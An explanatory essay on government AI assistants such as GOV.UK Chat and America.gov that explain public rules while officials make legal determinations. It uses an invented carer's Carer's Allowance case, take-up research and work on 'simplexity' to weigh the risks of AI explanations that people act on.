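# AI that explains public rules while humans make the final legal decision

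## What it means to explain a rule and to decide a case

Governments have begun to offer AI assistants that answer questions about benefits, taxes, visas and other public rules. Britain and the United States both opened one to the general public in 2026. The assistants run on language models, which are programs that generate text, and their operators connect them to official websites so that the answers follow published government text. The operators usually promise that the assistant explains the rules and that officials, the humans with legal authority to decide for a public body, still decide each person's case.

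The promise relies on a distinction between two acts. A determination is a decision by a public authority that fixes a person's legal rights or duties, such as an award, a refusal or a tax bill. An explanation is a statement of what the rules say, or how they seem to apply to facts a person has given, and it has no legal force of its own. The two are very different in law, but ordinary dealings with a benefits office include several things that fall between them.

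### A carer near the earnings limit

Ruth, an invented claimant, lives in Leeds and looks after her mother for about 40 hours a week. Her mother gets Attendance Allowance, a benefit for older people who need help because of a disability. Ruth has a part-time job in a garden centre, and she wonders whether she can claim Carer's Allowance.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, sets out the conditions in its online guide, *Carer's Allowance*. A carer in England or Wales must provide at least 35 hours of care a week to someone who gets a qualifying disability benefit, and must earn no more than £204 a week at 2026/27 rates. The allowance is £86.45 a week. The earnings limit applies to net pay, so Ruth first deducts income tax and National Insurance, the British payroll contribution. She can then deduct certain work costs, such as specialist clothing or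 travel between workplaces, and half of her pension contributions. If she pays someone to look after her mother while she works, she can deduct that too, up to half of her earnings. In the DWP's example, a carer who earns £100 a week and spends £60 on care can deduct only £50.

After tax and National Insurance, Ruth takes home £214 in a normal week. Deducting half of the £12 she pays into a pension leaves £208, which is still £4 over the limit. She also pays a neighbour £20 a week to sit with her mother, and deducting that leaves £188, which is within the limit.

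But about every fifth week she covers a colleague's shift and takes home £260. With the same deductions, her earnings for that week are £234. The allowance has no taper, so a carer who goes over the limit by a penny loses the whole week's payment. Sayce (2025) calls this the cliff edge in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, which the government commissioned after many carers had run up large debts. Ruth would lose £86.45 of benefit for earning £46 of extra pay.

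That changes if an official averages Ruth's earnings. Four weeks at £188 and one at £234 average £197.20 a week, which is under the limit. Under the 1996 regulations, an official "may" average earnings that fluctuate and have changed more than once. If the work has a recognisable cycle, the average covers one full cycle. Otherwise it covers five weeks, or another period that gives a more accurate figure. The word "may" gives the official discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes. Sayce quotes a 2003 ruling in which the judge called the exercise "more a matter of judgment than of science". Ruth's case therefore involves arithmetic that is easy to get wrong in a few places, and a question about averaging that has no answer until someone with authority decides it.

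### Six things a system might do

A government that wanted to help Ruth with a computer system could have it do any of six things.

The first step is to publish the rule, which does not change Ruth's legal position. What the DWP publishes is guidance, meaning an authority's own account of the law, and it is usually not the law. The law is in Acts of Parliament, regulations and the rulings that interpret them. Guidance can differ from the law for a long time. In the *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025), UK ministers accepted that the DWP's guidance on averaging between 2015 and summer 2025 "did not accurately reflect the statutory position". A statement to UK Parliament (2026) described plans to reassess the cases that the faulty guidance may have affected.

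Even a plain web page affects what people do. Carers read on the public page that the DWP might average their earnings, and many took this to mean that a busy week would not matter if a quiet one followed. But staff worked from narrower, unpublished instructions issued in 2020. Several told Sayce that they had never had a case where they could average earnings, or had one only "once in a blue moon". Carers who relied on the page found out years later that they owed money.

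Step two is to explain the rule, which means restating it in words that fit Ruth's question. This again changes nothing in law, but Ruth now reads one paragraph instead of a long guide and can't easily see what the paragraph leaves out. The source may also be incomplete. Suppose Ruth pays her mother's sister instead of a neighbour. The DWP's page says that the paid helper "must not be your spouse, partner, parent, child or sibling", and an aunt is none of those. Carers UK's *Carer's Allowance and the earnings limit* describes a wider exclusion, which also covers close relatives of the person who needs the care. On that reading, the aunt doesn't count, the £20 stays in Ruth's earnings, and she is over the limit at £208. If the charity has the rule right, an assistant could restate the official page accurately and still mislead her.

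Step three is to apply the rule to facts that Ruth states. She types in her wages, her pension payment and the neighbour's £20, and the system replies that she appears to be within the limit. This is still an explanation, and the official who later looks at her claim can disagree with it. But Ruth may use it to decide whether to claim, or whether to refuse the extra shift. The DWP backdates claims by three months at most, so if she qualified all along but a wrong "no" led her to put off claiming for a year, she would lose about nine months of payments, or roughly £3,370.

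Her fifth week is harder, because a careful system could tell her that an official may average her earnings, and that a five-week average would come to £197.20, but couldn't truthfully tell her that the official will do so. Sayce still recommended an online calculator for claimants, since carers have to decide about shifts on the spot. The government accepted this in part and began by researching what users need.

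Step four is to prepare and file the claim. Here the law does change, because a claim is a formal act that puts the DWP under a duty to decide and affects the date from which Ruth can be paid. Ruth is also answerable for the statements in it. The DWP warns in its full guide, *Carer's Allowance*, that people who give wrong information may face court or a penalty. Sayce found that officials often added a £50 civil penalty to overpayments in cases that involved no fraud. A system that fills in the form therefore makes statements on Ruth's behalf, and it makes choices that look clerical, such as whether to enter the neighbour's £20, without which she is over the limit, and whether to ask for backdating. The form has a question about when the allowance should start, and Citizens Advice, in its *Carer's Allowance*, tells people to request backdating there. For someone who was already eligible,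 three months of backdated payments come to about £1,120.

In step five, the system reads Ruth's claim and recommends that an official award or refuse it. The official still makes the determination on paper, but who decides in practice depends on whether the official has time to check the claim and how closely he or she does so. The DWP already uses something milder than a recommendation. When payroll data from the tax authority show a carer's pay above the limit, its computers create an alert. An algorithm ranks the alerts by how likely they are to change an award, and staff take them in that order. In 2022/23 staff investigated 50,000 alerts and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600 of them, so treating every alert as a finding would have been wrong about three times in four. Many of the remaining carers had already reported the change, or had expenses that brought them back under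 the limit.

Step six is to determine the claim, which gives Ruth either a right to the money or a refusal she can challenge. Officials currently do this for Carer's Allowance, partly because the DWP's old computer system can't handle expenses or wages that aren't paid weekly. But section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows most benefit decisions to be made by either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The DWP told JUSTICE, the legal reform charity that published *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), that the department automates steps in processing, not the decisions themselves. A writer in the barristers' magazine Counsel reads section 2 as presuming that a human takes responsibility for the computer. The writer warns that a system without real oversight might unlawfully "fetter" discretion, which means committing the authority in advance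 to one answer where the law requires it to keep an open mind.

Few people object in principle to a machine doing steps one and two, although many worry about how well it does them. Step six raises the question of whether a machine should ever make a determination, but everyone can tell when one has been made. Most of the trouble is in steps three to five, where a system applies the rule, files the claim or recommends the outcome. None of these is a determination, but any of them could in practice end Ruth's case.

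### How a claimant challenges a determination

If the DWP refuses Ruth, her first recourse is internal review, called mandatory reconsideration for British benefits, in which the DWP looks at its decision again. She has one month to ask for it, or longer if she has a good reason such as a bereavement or a stay in hospital. The official who reconsiders the case is the final arbiter only within the administration, before any court or tribunal becomes involved.

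The next stage is an appeal, in which an independent tribunal examines the facts and the law itself and can replace the DWP's decision with its own. A First-tier Tribunal ruling settles only the case before it, while Upper Tribunal rulings bind officials in later, similar cases. These bodies have disagreed about averaging earnings. A 2012 ruling led the DWP to average only forwards, from what it knew at the time. In 2023 another judge averaged with hindsight. In a case reported in the press in early 2025, a First-tier judge averaged a carer's earnings over a whole year, which eliminated her supposed overpayment.

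Judicial review is narrower. A court asks whether the authority acted lawfully, for instance whether it had the power it used and followed a fair procedure, not whether the court itself would have made the same choice. If the court finds a fault, it normally sends the matter back for a new decision.

Reconsideration and appeal both require an existing determination. If an assistant wrongly tells Ruth that she earns too much, and she never claims as a result, there is no determination to reconsider or appeal.

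### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

The Government Digital Service, which runs the central government website GOV.UK, built the British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, with models from the AI company Anthropic. It let users of its phone app try the assistant from 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May, according to its announcement *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In the first weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and benefits, tax and driving were the three most popular subjects.

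GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches passages from a chosen set of documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. The Government Digital Service describes how the tool works in a transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, published in October 2025 during a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, and in a technical post, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

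Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages. The team removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot, which leaves roughly 100,000 pages. Software then splits these pages at their headings into about 700,000 passages, so that a section on expenses, for example, stays together and keeps its title. A separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

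The system checks each question for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. A language model sorts the remaining messages into kinds, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK content can answer, and the system handles each kind differently. If GOV.UK content can answer the question, the system turns the words into numbers, as it did with the passages, and looks for the closest matches, so Ruth can ask about "paying my neighbour" and still reach a passage about "care costs". The system then reorders the matches to favour more current and relevant types of page.

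The best passages go to the language model, which at the time of the record was Claude Sonnet 4. It is instructed to write only from those passages, ignore what it learned in training, and cite the pages it used. Where GOV.UK has no complete answer, the model gives a partial one. Another model then checks the draft's tone and quality and whether it gives advice, and the user sees the draft only if it passes.

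The design thus tries to stop advice both before and after the answer. That is a serious attempt to stay at step two, but the line between information and advice is blurry. "Do pension contributions count?" is a request for information, and "Should I take the Saturday shift?" is a request for advice. "I take home £214 and pay a neighbour £20, so can I claim?" could be either, and it is probably the question that someone like Ruth most wants to ask. The Government Digital Service says that the tool "does not attempt to provide advice", but in the transparency record it also describes the tool as giving people guidance "tailored to their specific circumstances", which sounds a good deal like step three. The model also has access only to what the government has published on GOV.UK, so it could not have used the unpublished instructions that decided most averaging cases after 2020.

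The record's entry on appeals and review reads, "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." This is correct if "decisions" means determinations, because no official at the DWP uses GOV.UK Chat to decide Ruth's claim. It is much less convincing if the word includes Ruth's own decisions about whether to claim and which shifts to work, because the product is meant to help with those. The entry on "human review" fits this second reading. In it, the Government Digital Service writes that the user can see the source pages and should check the answer against them, so the human reviewer is the claimant rather than a member of staff.

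### America.gov

The American counterpart, America.gov, is newer and covers more ground. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, reports that the National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site and that the General Services Administration, the federal government's property and purchasing agency, operates it. Two commercial models, Grok and Gemini, generate the answers. The operators say that the site turns "29,000 websites into one" and that every answer draws on official government websites and links to the originals. Users don't need an account.

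At launch, the site only gave information. It could tell people how to replace a Social Security card or compare Medicare plans, but it couldn't do either for them. That may change soon. The operators promise forms, applications and renewals by early 2027, and Robles reports in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (2026) that the president signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

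America.gov turns down some requests for tax, financial or legal advice, but it also invites people to describe their situation, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", which invites step three. One exchange from launch day shows how little a disclaimer may change. In *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reporters describe asking the site about a third term for Donald Trump. The site replied that the Constitution lets nobody win the presidency more than twice and that Trump had already won it twice, then added, "I am not giving legal advice." It had stated the rule and the facts and left out only the conclusion. The reporters also found that the site at first named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 election, but began to decline the question as political while Trump was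 still speaking at the launch. Unlike readers of a printed leaflet, two people who ask an assistant the same thing on the same day may get different accounts of what the government says.

### Four positions

People take four main positions on the division between explaining rules and deciding cases. The first is that AI should explain the rules to as many people as possible while officials make every decision. The second is that an official explanation already settles many claims, because people act on it and never reach an official. The third is that a legitimate decision needs a human arbiter, however accurate the machine becomes. The fourth is that machines should be allowed to decide cases, at least routine ones, with humans hearing the appeals.

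## The case for AI that explains and officials who decide

The British government defends having AI explain the rules and officials decide mainly as a way to improve access. When GOV.UK Chat launched, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that "navigating government has felt like a full-time job" and that people shouldn't have to search hundreds of pages for a simple answer. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* quotes her and reports that the tax authority alone handles about 100,000 calls a day. On this view, a legal right to a benefit does little for people who have never heard of it or who wrongly believe they don't qualify. Defenders also argue that if officials make the decisions, people can correct a wrong explanation before it leads to a binding decision, and nobody has to rewrite the law on who decides and how to appeal.

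### Three kinds of burden

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the costs of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs come from forms, supporting documents and repeated proof of eligibility. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a sense of losing control over one's affairs. Ruth could face all three. She has to work out what counts as earnings, fill in the form and show what she pays her neighbour, and she may dislike asking the state for money.

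In the American research that Moynihan and colleagues review, nearly everyone entitled to Social Security receives it, while only about two-thirds of those entitled to food assistance do. Means-tested programmes have to check who is eligible, and the checks burden applicants. Many people also don't know the rules. Surveys of people entitled to the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up low pay through the tax system, found that 43% were unaware of it and 33% wrongly thought they didn't qualify.

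An assistant lowers learning costs by searching the guidance for people. Ruth doesn't have to know which guide covers her neighbour's £20, or read the conditions that don't apply to her. Webb explains in *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* that AI Studio, a British government team that experiments with AI agents, uses the three costs as prompts for new features, such as an agent for people who don't know that a service meant for them exists.

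An assistant that only explains leaves compliance costs mostly unchanged, since Ruth still has to complete the form, but it might ease some psychological costs. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Americans who had applied for food assistance and been refused at least once, and let them try an assistant built on a state policy manual. Some expected to ask questions more freely without a caseworker watching. But the researchers found that such a system creates new burdens, and they worry that people trust it more than they should. With only ten participants, all from one Reddit forum and nearly all with degrees, the study can't show how common either reaction is.

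Some burdens are deliberate. Moynihan and colleagues describe how the burden of getting Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, changed in Wisconsin with the political outlook of three governors. Some burdens also have a legitimate purpose. An assistant can make a long form easier to understand, but only the government can shorten it.

### What happens when people get better information

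Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, tested better explanations on people who were missing out on the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). With the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), they wrote to 35,050 tax filers in California who appeared to qualify for 2009 but hadn't claimed the credit or answered a first reminder. To claim, people only had to sign a one-page worksheet and return it in a stamped envelope.

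The researchers varied the letters at random, while the law was the same for everyone. Among people who got a dense notice, much like the first reminder, and a worksheet with extra questions, 14% responded. A cleaner notice with a shorter worksheet raised that to 23%, and putting the possible size of the credit in the headline raised it to 31%. The extra questions covered conditions that everyone in the experiment already met, yet including them lowered the response by four percentage points. Enclosing a flyer with more information about the programme lowered it by nearly as much. In every group, the IRS turned down claims from only about 1% of the people who got a letter, so simpler letters did not bring in many ineligible claimants.

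This is good evidence for a system that picks out the two sentences a person needs, and a reason to be wary of one that answers a simple question with everything it can find. But everyone got some kind of letter, so the experiment mostly compares ways of explaining a rule.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, compared information with practical help. They studied about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania, aged 60 or over, who weren't enrolled in SNAP, the main American food assistance programme, but probably qualified because they were on Medicaid. One third received nothing. The state sent another third a letter and a reminder postcard to tell them they were likely to be eligible and give them a state phone number. The rest received almost the same letter, but with the number of a non-profit organisation whose staff asked callers about their circumstances, estimated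 the benefit, filled in and submitted the application, and helped to gather documents. After nine months, 6% of those sent nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent only information and 18% of those also offered help.

Information alone therefore nearly doubled enrolment, at a cost of about $20 for each extra person enrolled, against about $60 for information with help. But the letter raised enrolment by only five percentage points, and the help added another seven. About 30% of people phoned in both groups, so the difference probably came from what happened after they called. About 75% of applications succeeded in all three groups, which suggests that neither the letter nor the help encouraged hopeless claims. The more generous service also kept the division of labour, since outsiders explained the rules, applied them to people's facts and filled in the forms, while the state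 still made the decisions.

Information seems to do much less when a hard task follows it. Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, ran six trials in California, the largest with over a million observations, in which public agencies and a charity sent letters or text messages about the credit. Many people followed the links, but the messages had no meaningful effect on claiming. The trials targeted people who might not be filing tax returns. To claim the credit, they would have had to file one, perhaps for the first time, which is much more work than signing a worksheet.

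The two successful experiments also differ from a public assistant because they used government records to find people who probably qualified, and then wrote to them. An assistant like GOV.UK Chat has no such records and only answers questions people ask it, so it can't reach a carer who has never wondered whether carers are entitled to anything. The experiments support the claim that people miss out because they lack clear information, but they are weaker evidence that an assistant would reach the people who need it.

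Easier access might not benefit the people who most need help. Economists have long argued that a difficult application might usefully discourage people who don't need the money much, so making it easier could send more money to them. The EITC experiment suggests the opposite, since complexity did the most harm to the poorest recipients. In Pennsylvania, though, the people who enrolled because of a letter or help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without either, and the 70% who never called looked needier than those who did. GOV.UK Chat might also miss needier people, since at launch it required a fairly recent smartphone.

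### Correcting an explanation before it binds

AI assistants sometimes make mistakes. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the assistant's latest accuracy score as 90%. The argument from reversibility is that an error in an explanation does less harm than the same error in a determination, so a government can reasonably use a system to explain rules before it would trust that system to decide cases.

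Suppose the assistant overlooks the neighbour's £20 and tells Ruth she is over the limit at £208. If she claims anyway, the official applies the regulations to her actual figures, and the assistant's answer has no legal weight. If an official makes the same mistake in a determination, the refusal stands until Ruth gets it overturned.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a failure of each kind. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, but a landlord could still check the law before turning anyone away. Michigan's automated fraud system, which had an error rate of 93%, officially accused nearly 40,000 applicants for unemployment benefits of fraud, and they then had to fight the accusation.

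Wrong explanations are also easier to fix than wrong decisions. An operator who finds a wrong answer can correct the page or the system behind it for everyone who asks afterwards. An agency has to reopen wrong decisions case by case, as the DWP has to with the carers whose earnings it may have averaged wrongly.

The argument is much stronger when the assistant wrongly says "yes" than when it wrongly says "no". If it tells Ruth that payments to her aunt count, she claims and an official has a chance to notice the mistake. If it wrongly tells her "no", she may never claim, so no official sees the mistake. The argument also assumes that people can and do check what they read. GOV.UK Chat links to its sources so that they can, but Computer Weekly found a gap in the app's accessibility statement of March 2026. On Android phones, people who navigate with an external keyboard couldn't select individual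 links in the assistant's answers.

### Keeping legal powers where they are

Dividing the work this way requires very little new law. If the DWP refuses Ruth, the department is answerable for the refusal, and she can challenge it as she could before GOV.UK Chat existed. She doesn't have to find out how a language model reached its answer, because she is appealing against the department's decision.

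Limiting AI to explanation avoids a good deal of legal uncertainty in the United States. Federal rules reserve benefit determinations for "merit staff", meaning civil servants whose status is supposed to protect their decisions from politics. Ho and colleagues show that other rules push states to buy their technology from outside vendors, so states that want to automate part of a determination can't be sure what the law allows. A tool that only explains the rules carries less legal risk, at least while its answers stay general.

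An AI assistant could also reduce officials' workload. During the pandemic, American unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their usual number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its staff grew by only 42%. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants waited more than a month for their money. If an assistant handles routine questions, officials have more time for claims, which should make their decisions better as well as faster.

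Ho and colleagues would go further than the strict division and let AI help officials make decisions. Whether AI explains rules or assists with decisions, they say the agency must measure how well it works and whether it makes more errors than humans doing the same job. They argue that adopting AI without such evaluation probably violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They think testing is practical because the IRS has long evaluated its telephone help lines, including after adding machine assistance. Yet they found that rigorous testing of the states' chatbots was "sorely lacking".

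### The line that court clerks draw

American courts have worked with a similar division for decades. About three-quarters of civil cases in state trial courts involve at least one person without a lawyer, and these people ask the clerks for help. Courts traditionally told clerks not to give "legal advice". But Greacen (1995) complained in *No Legal Advice from Court Personnel* that a clerk asked to define the term would give no definition, or a circular one like "giving advice about the law". Clerks who feared breaking a rule they didn't understand often gave no help at all.

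Greacen, who had run state and federal court offices, proposed drawing the line according to the court's duty of impartiality. Staff should explain the law and the procedure to both sides equally, and leave every choice to the person concerned. In a later article, Greacen (2022), in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, counts 38 states that have adopted guidance or training on this basis. The Illinois Supreme Court's *What information Can I Provide to Court Users?* (2025), a card for staff to keep on their desks, reduces the distinction to "could" and "should". The two sources give examples like these:

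| A person asks | Staff can | Staff can't |
|---|---|---|
| How should I serve these papers? | Describe the three approved methods | Choose one |
| Should I settle or go to trial? | Hand over a guide to preparing for trial | Say which is wiser |
| What do I write on this form? | Supply the form and check that it is complete | Suggest the words |
| Will I win? | Explain how to put an issue before the court | Predict the ruling |

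When someone asks a clerk what they should do, Greacen recommends that the clerk ask what the person needs to know in order to decide, and then answer that instead of simply refusing. An assistant could treat Ruth's question about the Saturday shift the same way. It could give her the earnings limit, list the deductions and mention that an official may average her pay, and she would decide about the shift herself.

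The model is less helpful when someone wants a rule applied to their own facts. Illinois defines advice as guidance on a person's rights and obligations "in light of their unique facts and circumstances", which seems to rule out telling Ruth whether £214 a week is too much. Minnesota, however, lets court staff use a calculator to show what child support would be on given facts. An assistant that followed Minnesota's approach could do Ruth's sums. So even courts that accept the distinction disagree about how it applies to the kind of question a benefits claimant is likely to ask.

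The reason for the line also doesn't fit a benefits office well. A court clerk who advises one party may harm the other, but Ruth has no opponent in a claim for Carer's Allowance. Maryland's court help centres do give legal advice. Greacen watched them at work and thought people were better off for it, but he couldn't reconcile the practice with a court's impartiality. A benefits department has less of that difficulty, so it needs another reason for refusing to advise. The best one is probably that the person or system explaining the rule can't speak for the official who will decide.

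### When people ask about their own case

The Government Digital Service reports that more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat about 26,000 questions during its pilots. For some, general information wasn't enough, and they wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their personal information, which the assistant doesn't offer. The report doesn't give a figure for how many wanted this, but the wish is easy to understand. Ruth, for example, would rather have someone look at her payslips than read a clear explanation of the rule on payslips.

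Ho and colleagues found the same problem when they audited the chatbots of American state agencies. The chatbots made it harder to separate general guidance from advice on a particular claim, which agencies have usually left to civil servants.

Defenders reply that the assistant should hand the person over to a human. The Government Digital Service is working towards connecting users with the right departmental staff in the same chat, so that the assistant explains the general rule and someone with access to the records answers the personal question. At the official launch, it still listed better routes to departments as something to explore. These staff might use an assistant themselves. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

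This is a reasonable answer if there are enough people to take the calls. In Pennsylvania, more than half of the gain in enrolment came from having staff go through the application with each caller, which cost three times as much per extra enrollee as the letters did. A government that introduced an assistant and then cut its advisers would save money by removing the kind of help that produced most of that gain. An adviser also may not be the official who decides. Ruth might be passed to someone who can see every payslip but can't promise her that the DWP will average her earnings.

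## The case that an official explanation already settles many claims

The argument from reversibility works only if someone who gets a wrong explanation later meets an official. Critics reply that many people read the explanation, decide what to do and stop there, so the explanation settles their case. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, make this argument about US federal agencies in *Automated Agencies* (2023). They write that for most members of the public the government's explanations of the law are "practically binding".

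### How simplexity works

Blank and Osofsky call the problem simplexity. A government engages in simplexity when it presents complex law as clear and simple without simplifying the law itself by repealing complicated provisions.

Laws are often complex for a reason. Legislatures add conditions and exceptions so that benefits reach the right people, and they leave some questions open so that officials or courts can look at individual cases. Agencies then have to explain these laws to people who won't read them in full. In the United States, the Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires agencies to be "clear" and "concise", and few have enough staff to talk everyone through the details.

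So the agency leaves things out. Blank and Osofsky found tools that omitted exceptions, described unsettled law as settled, or added the agency's own interpretation without labeling it. Readers get a short, confident answer, often addressed to "you", with no sign of what is missing. Most have no lawyer to tell them what was left out, and they act on what they read.

Suppose an assistant tells Ruth, "You can't get Carer's Allowance if you earn more than £204 a week after tax and expenses." This is a good summary for a carer with steady pay, but it omits the official's power to average fluctuating earnings. Ruth may turn down the extra shift, or not claim at all, because of a rule that might not apply to her in that form.

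Simplexity is hard to avoid because each step is reasonable. An agency that refused to shorten anything would leave people with statutes they can't use. Blank and Osofsky accept this, but they think simplexity harms democracy as well as individuals, because people who believe the law is simple have less reason to complain to the legislature about its complexity.

### What the study of federal tools found

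In *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), Blank and Osofsky describe their research on these tools from 2019 to 2023. They began it for a tax conference and expanded it in 2021 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. They surveyed what every federal agency was doing and compared the most developed tools' answers with the statutes, regulations and rulings. In autumn 2021 they held ten interviews with officials from the tax, immigration and student aid agencies, and from the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies build such tools. They chose the examples themselves, so the study is much better evidence of how errors arise than of how common they are.

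They looked most closely at two tools, neither of which composed its own text. Emma, run by U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, matches a question typed in ordinary words to a topic and returns a prepared answer with links. The Interactive Tax Assistant, which the IRS opened to the public in 2010, takes people through a fixed series of questions and then shows a page headed "Answers". It covered 55 topics by January 2021 and had over five million visits in 2020.

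In one of their test questions, a permanent resident of the United States who wants to spend up to eight months abroad with a sick relative asks Emma, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" Emma replies that a trip of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". This is true but incomplete. To become a citizen, a permanent resident must normally live in the country continuously for five years, and under the regulations an absence between six months and a year breaks that period unless she can prove otherwise. If she relied on Emma's answer, she could keep her green card but delay her citizenship by years.

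The warning was on the agency's website, but to find it she would have had to click a link about "physical presence", which didn't obviously concern her, and then read a page that opened underneath the chat window. A lawyer would probably have asked about her plans for citizenship before answering.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument from reversibility. An official may apply the law correctly when she applies for citizenship, but by then she has already made the trip. After a wrong "yes", the harm may occur when an official makes the correct decision.

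In the interviews, officials showed little concern about such cases. They were confident in the answers because agency staff had approved every one, and one official said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate". Some thought that people didn't rely on the tools, since these only repeated what was on the website. Another said the agency had learned from testing that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". Agencies judged the tools by user numbers, satisfaction surveys and how rarely a tool replied "I don't know", and Emma's answer about the eight-month trip could do well on all of these measures.

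Blank and Osofsky add in *Automating Federal Agencies* that agency lawyers were often unsure how the tools produced their guidance. The people in charge mostly had technical or project-management backgrounds and tended to think the tools' guidance wasn't "law". That is formally correct, but it doesn't explain why the agencies advertised the tools so heavily if they expected nobody to act on the answers.

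### Why a wrong "no" leaves no trace

Self-screening means ruling yourself out before you apply. If an assistant wrongly tells Ruth that she doesn't qualify and she believes it, she won't apply. She then gets no refusal, no official reasons and no appeal, and the DWP doesn't learn of the mistake.

Suppose 1,000 carers who qualify ask an assistant about their earnings. It wrongly tells 50 of them that they earn too much, and 40 believe it and don't claim. The DWP receives 960 claims and, if its officials make no mistakes, awards all of them. Its records contain no wrongful refusals or successful appeals, yet the other 40 each lose about £4,500 a year.

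A mistake is more likely to come to light when people are wrongly told they can claim something than when they are wrongly told they can't. In an example from Blank and Osofsky, the Interactive Tax Assistant tells a car salesman that he can deduct the cost of a business degree. The IRS has often contested such deductions in court, with mixed results, so an auditor might well challenge his. Tax and benefits agencies look for people who have claimed too much, but they rarely have a similar process for finding people who claimed too little or nothing.

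Some of the answers in the study could cause this kind of unnoticed loss. In one example, a university offers a student a swimming scholarship on condition that she competes and helps with fundraising. Her parents ask the Interactive Tax Assistant whether the scholarship is taxable, and the tool asks how much of the money is "payment for services". They answer "All", and it tells them the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the university won't cancel it when the student can't take part, for instance because of an injury. The tool never asks whether the university could cancel the scholarship in that case. The parents might still owe the tax, because the offer letter also requires her to meet health and fitness standards, but they would pay without knowing they had an argument against it.

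People can miss out on an official's discretion even more easily. In another example, a permanent resident waited out the pandemic in Canada for more than a year. Emma's answer implied that such a long absence could endanger her status, and it didn't mention that border officers were considering the pandemic case by case. Someone who read it might never have tried to return. Ruth is in a similar position with averaging, since an official can use discretion in her favour only if she claims.

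These losses probably fall mostly on people with unusual circumstances. *Exceptional Cases* (2025) recounts another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, in which the IRS tool denies a deduction for a home health aide to someone who arguably qualifies. Blank and Osofsky suspect the IRS chose answers that would be right for most taxpayers. That is a sensible way to write a leaflet, but a tool built this way can have a good overall accuracy score while being wrong about nearly everyone in a small group.

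There is little evidence on how many people decide not to claim because of an official explanation. Blank and Osofsky interviewed no users, so they don't know how many people followed the answers they criticise. In surveys, a third of people entitled to the Earned Income Tax Credit thought they didn't qualify, but the surveys don't show where they got that idea. In the Pennsylvania experiment, an official letter saying "you probably qualify" led more people to apply. An official "no" seems likely to have the reverse effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

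However, Emma did not substantially reduce calls to the immigration agency, which it was built partly to do. Many people evidently still wanted to talk to someone, although the figures don't show whether those callers had used Emma. The claim that most people stop at the explanation is therefore plausible for some questions but unproven. A government could test it by following up a random sample of people who asked about eligibility, having an adviser assess their circumstances properly, and checking who went on to claim.

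### What happened with Carer's Allowance

The British dispute over Carer's Allowance is the best-documented example here of official explanations shaping what people did and what they owed. People, not an AI assistant, wrote the guidance involved.

The GOV.UK page on averaging earnings didn't give a period, and Sayce found that many carers assumed it was the tax year. In its annual letter, the DWP warned that a carer who earned too much "even by 1p" might lose the allowance, but it also referred readers to that page. Sayce couldn't establish why the DWP had introduced the unpublished 2020 instructions that made averaging so rare. The DWP appeared to have introduced them without testing or wider input from its policy or legal teams.

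Asking didn't always help. One carer told the review, "I rang 8 or 9 times and kept getting a different answer." Another had asked whether to report changing hours every week and was told that only a significant change mattered. The DWP later asked that carer to repay more than £10,000. Many carers also knew that the DWP received their payroll data from the tax authority, so they took silence to mean they were within the rules. But the DWP was examining only about half of the alerts the data produced.

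By February 2025, about 86,900 people in England and Wales owed money because they had earned over the limit. Between 2019 and 2024, the DWP detected such an overpayment for one in five claimants who combined caring with paid work. Debt from all types of Carer's Allowance overpayment rose from £150 million in 2018/19 to £250 million in 2023/24. The average new overpayment that year was £988, but 339 were for more than £10,000. Carers received 46% of the civil penalties the DWP issued in 2024/25.

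Sayce concluded that widespread carelessness by carers was not the cause. The DWP had never clearly told them what to report, and its 2020 instructions were inconsistent with the regulations. The review recommended that the department stop treating debts with these causes as recoverable.

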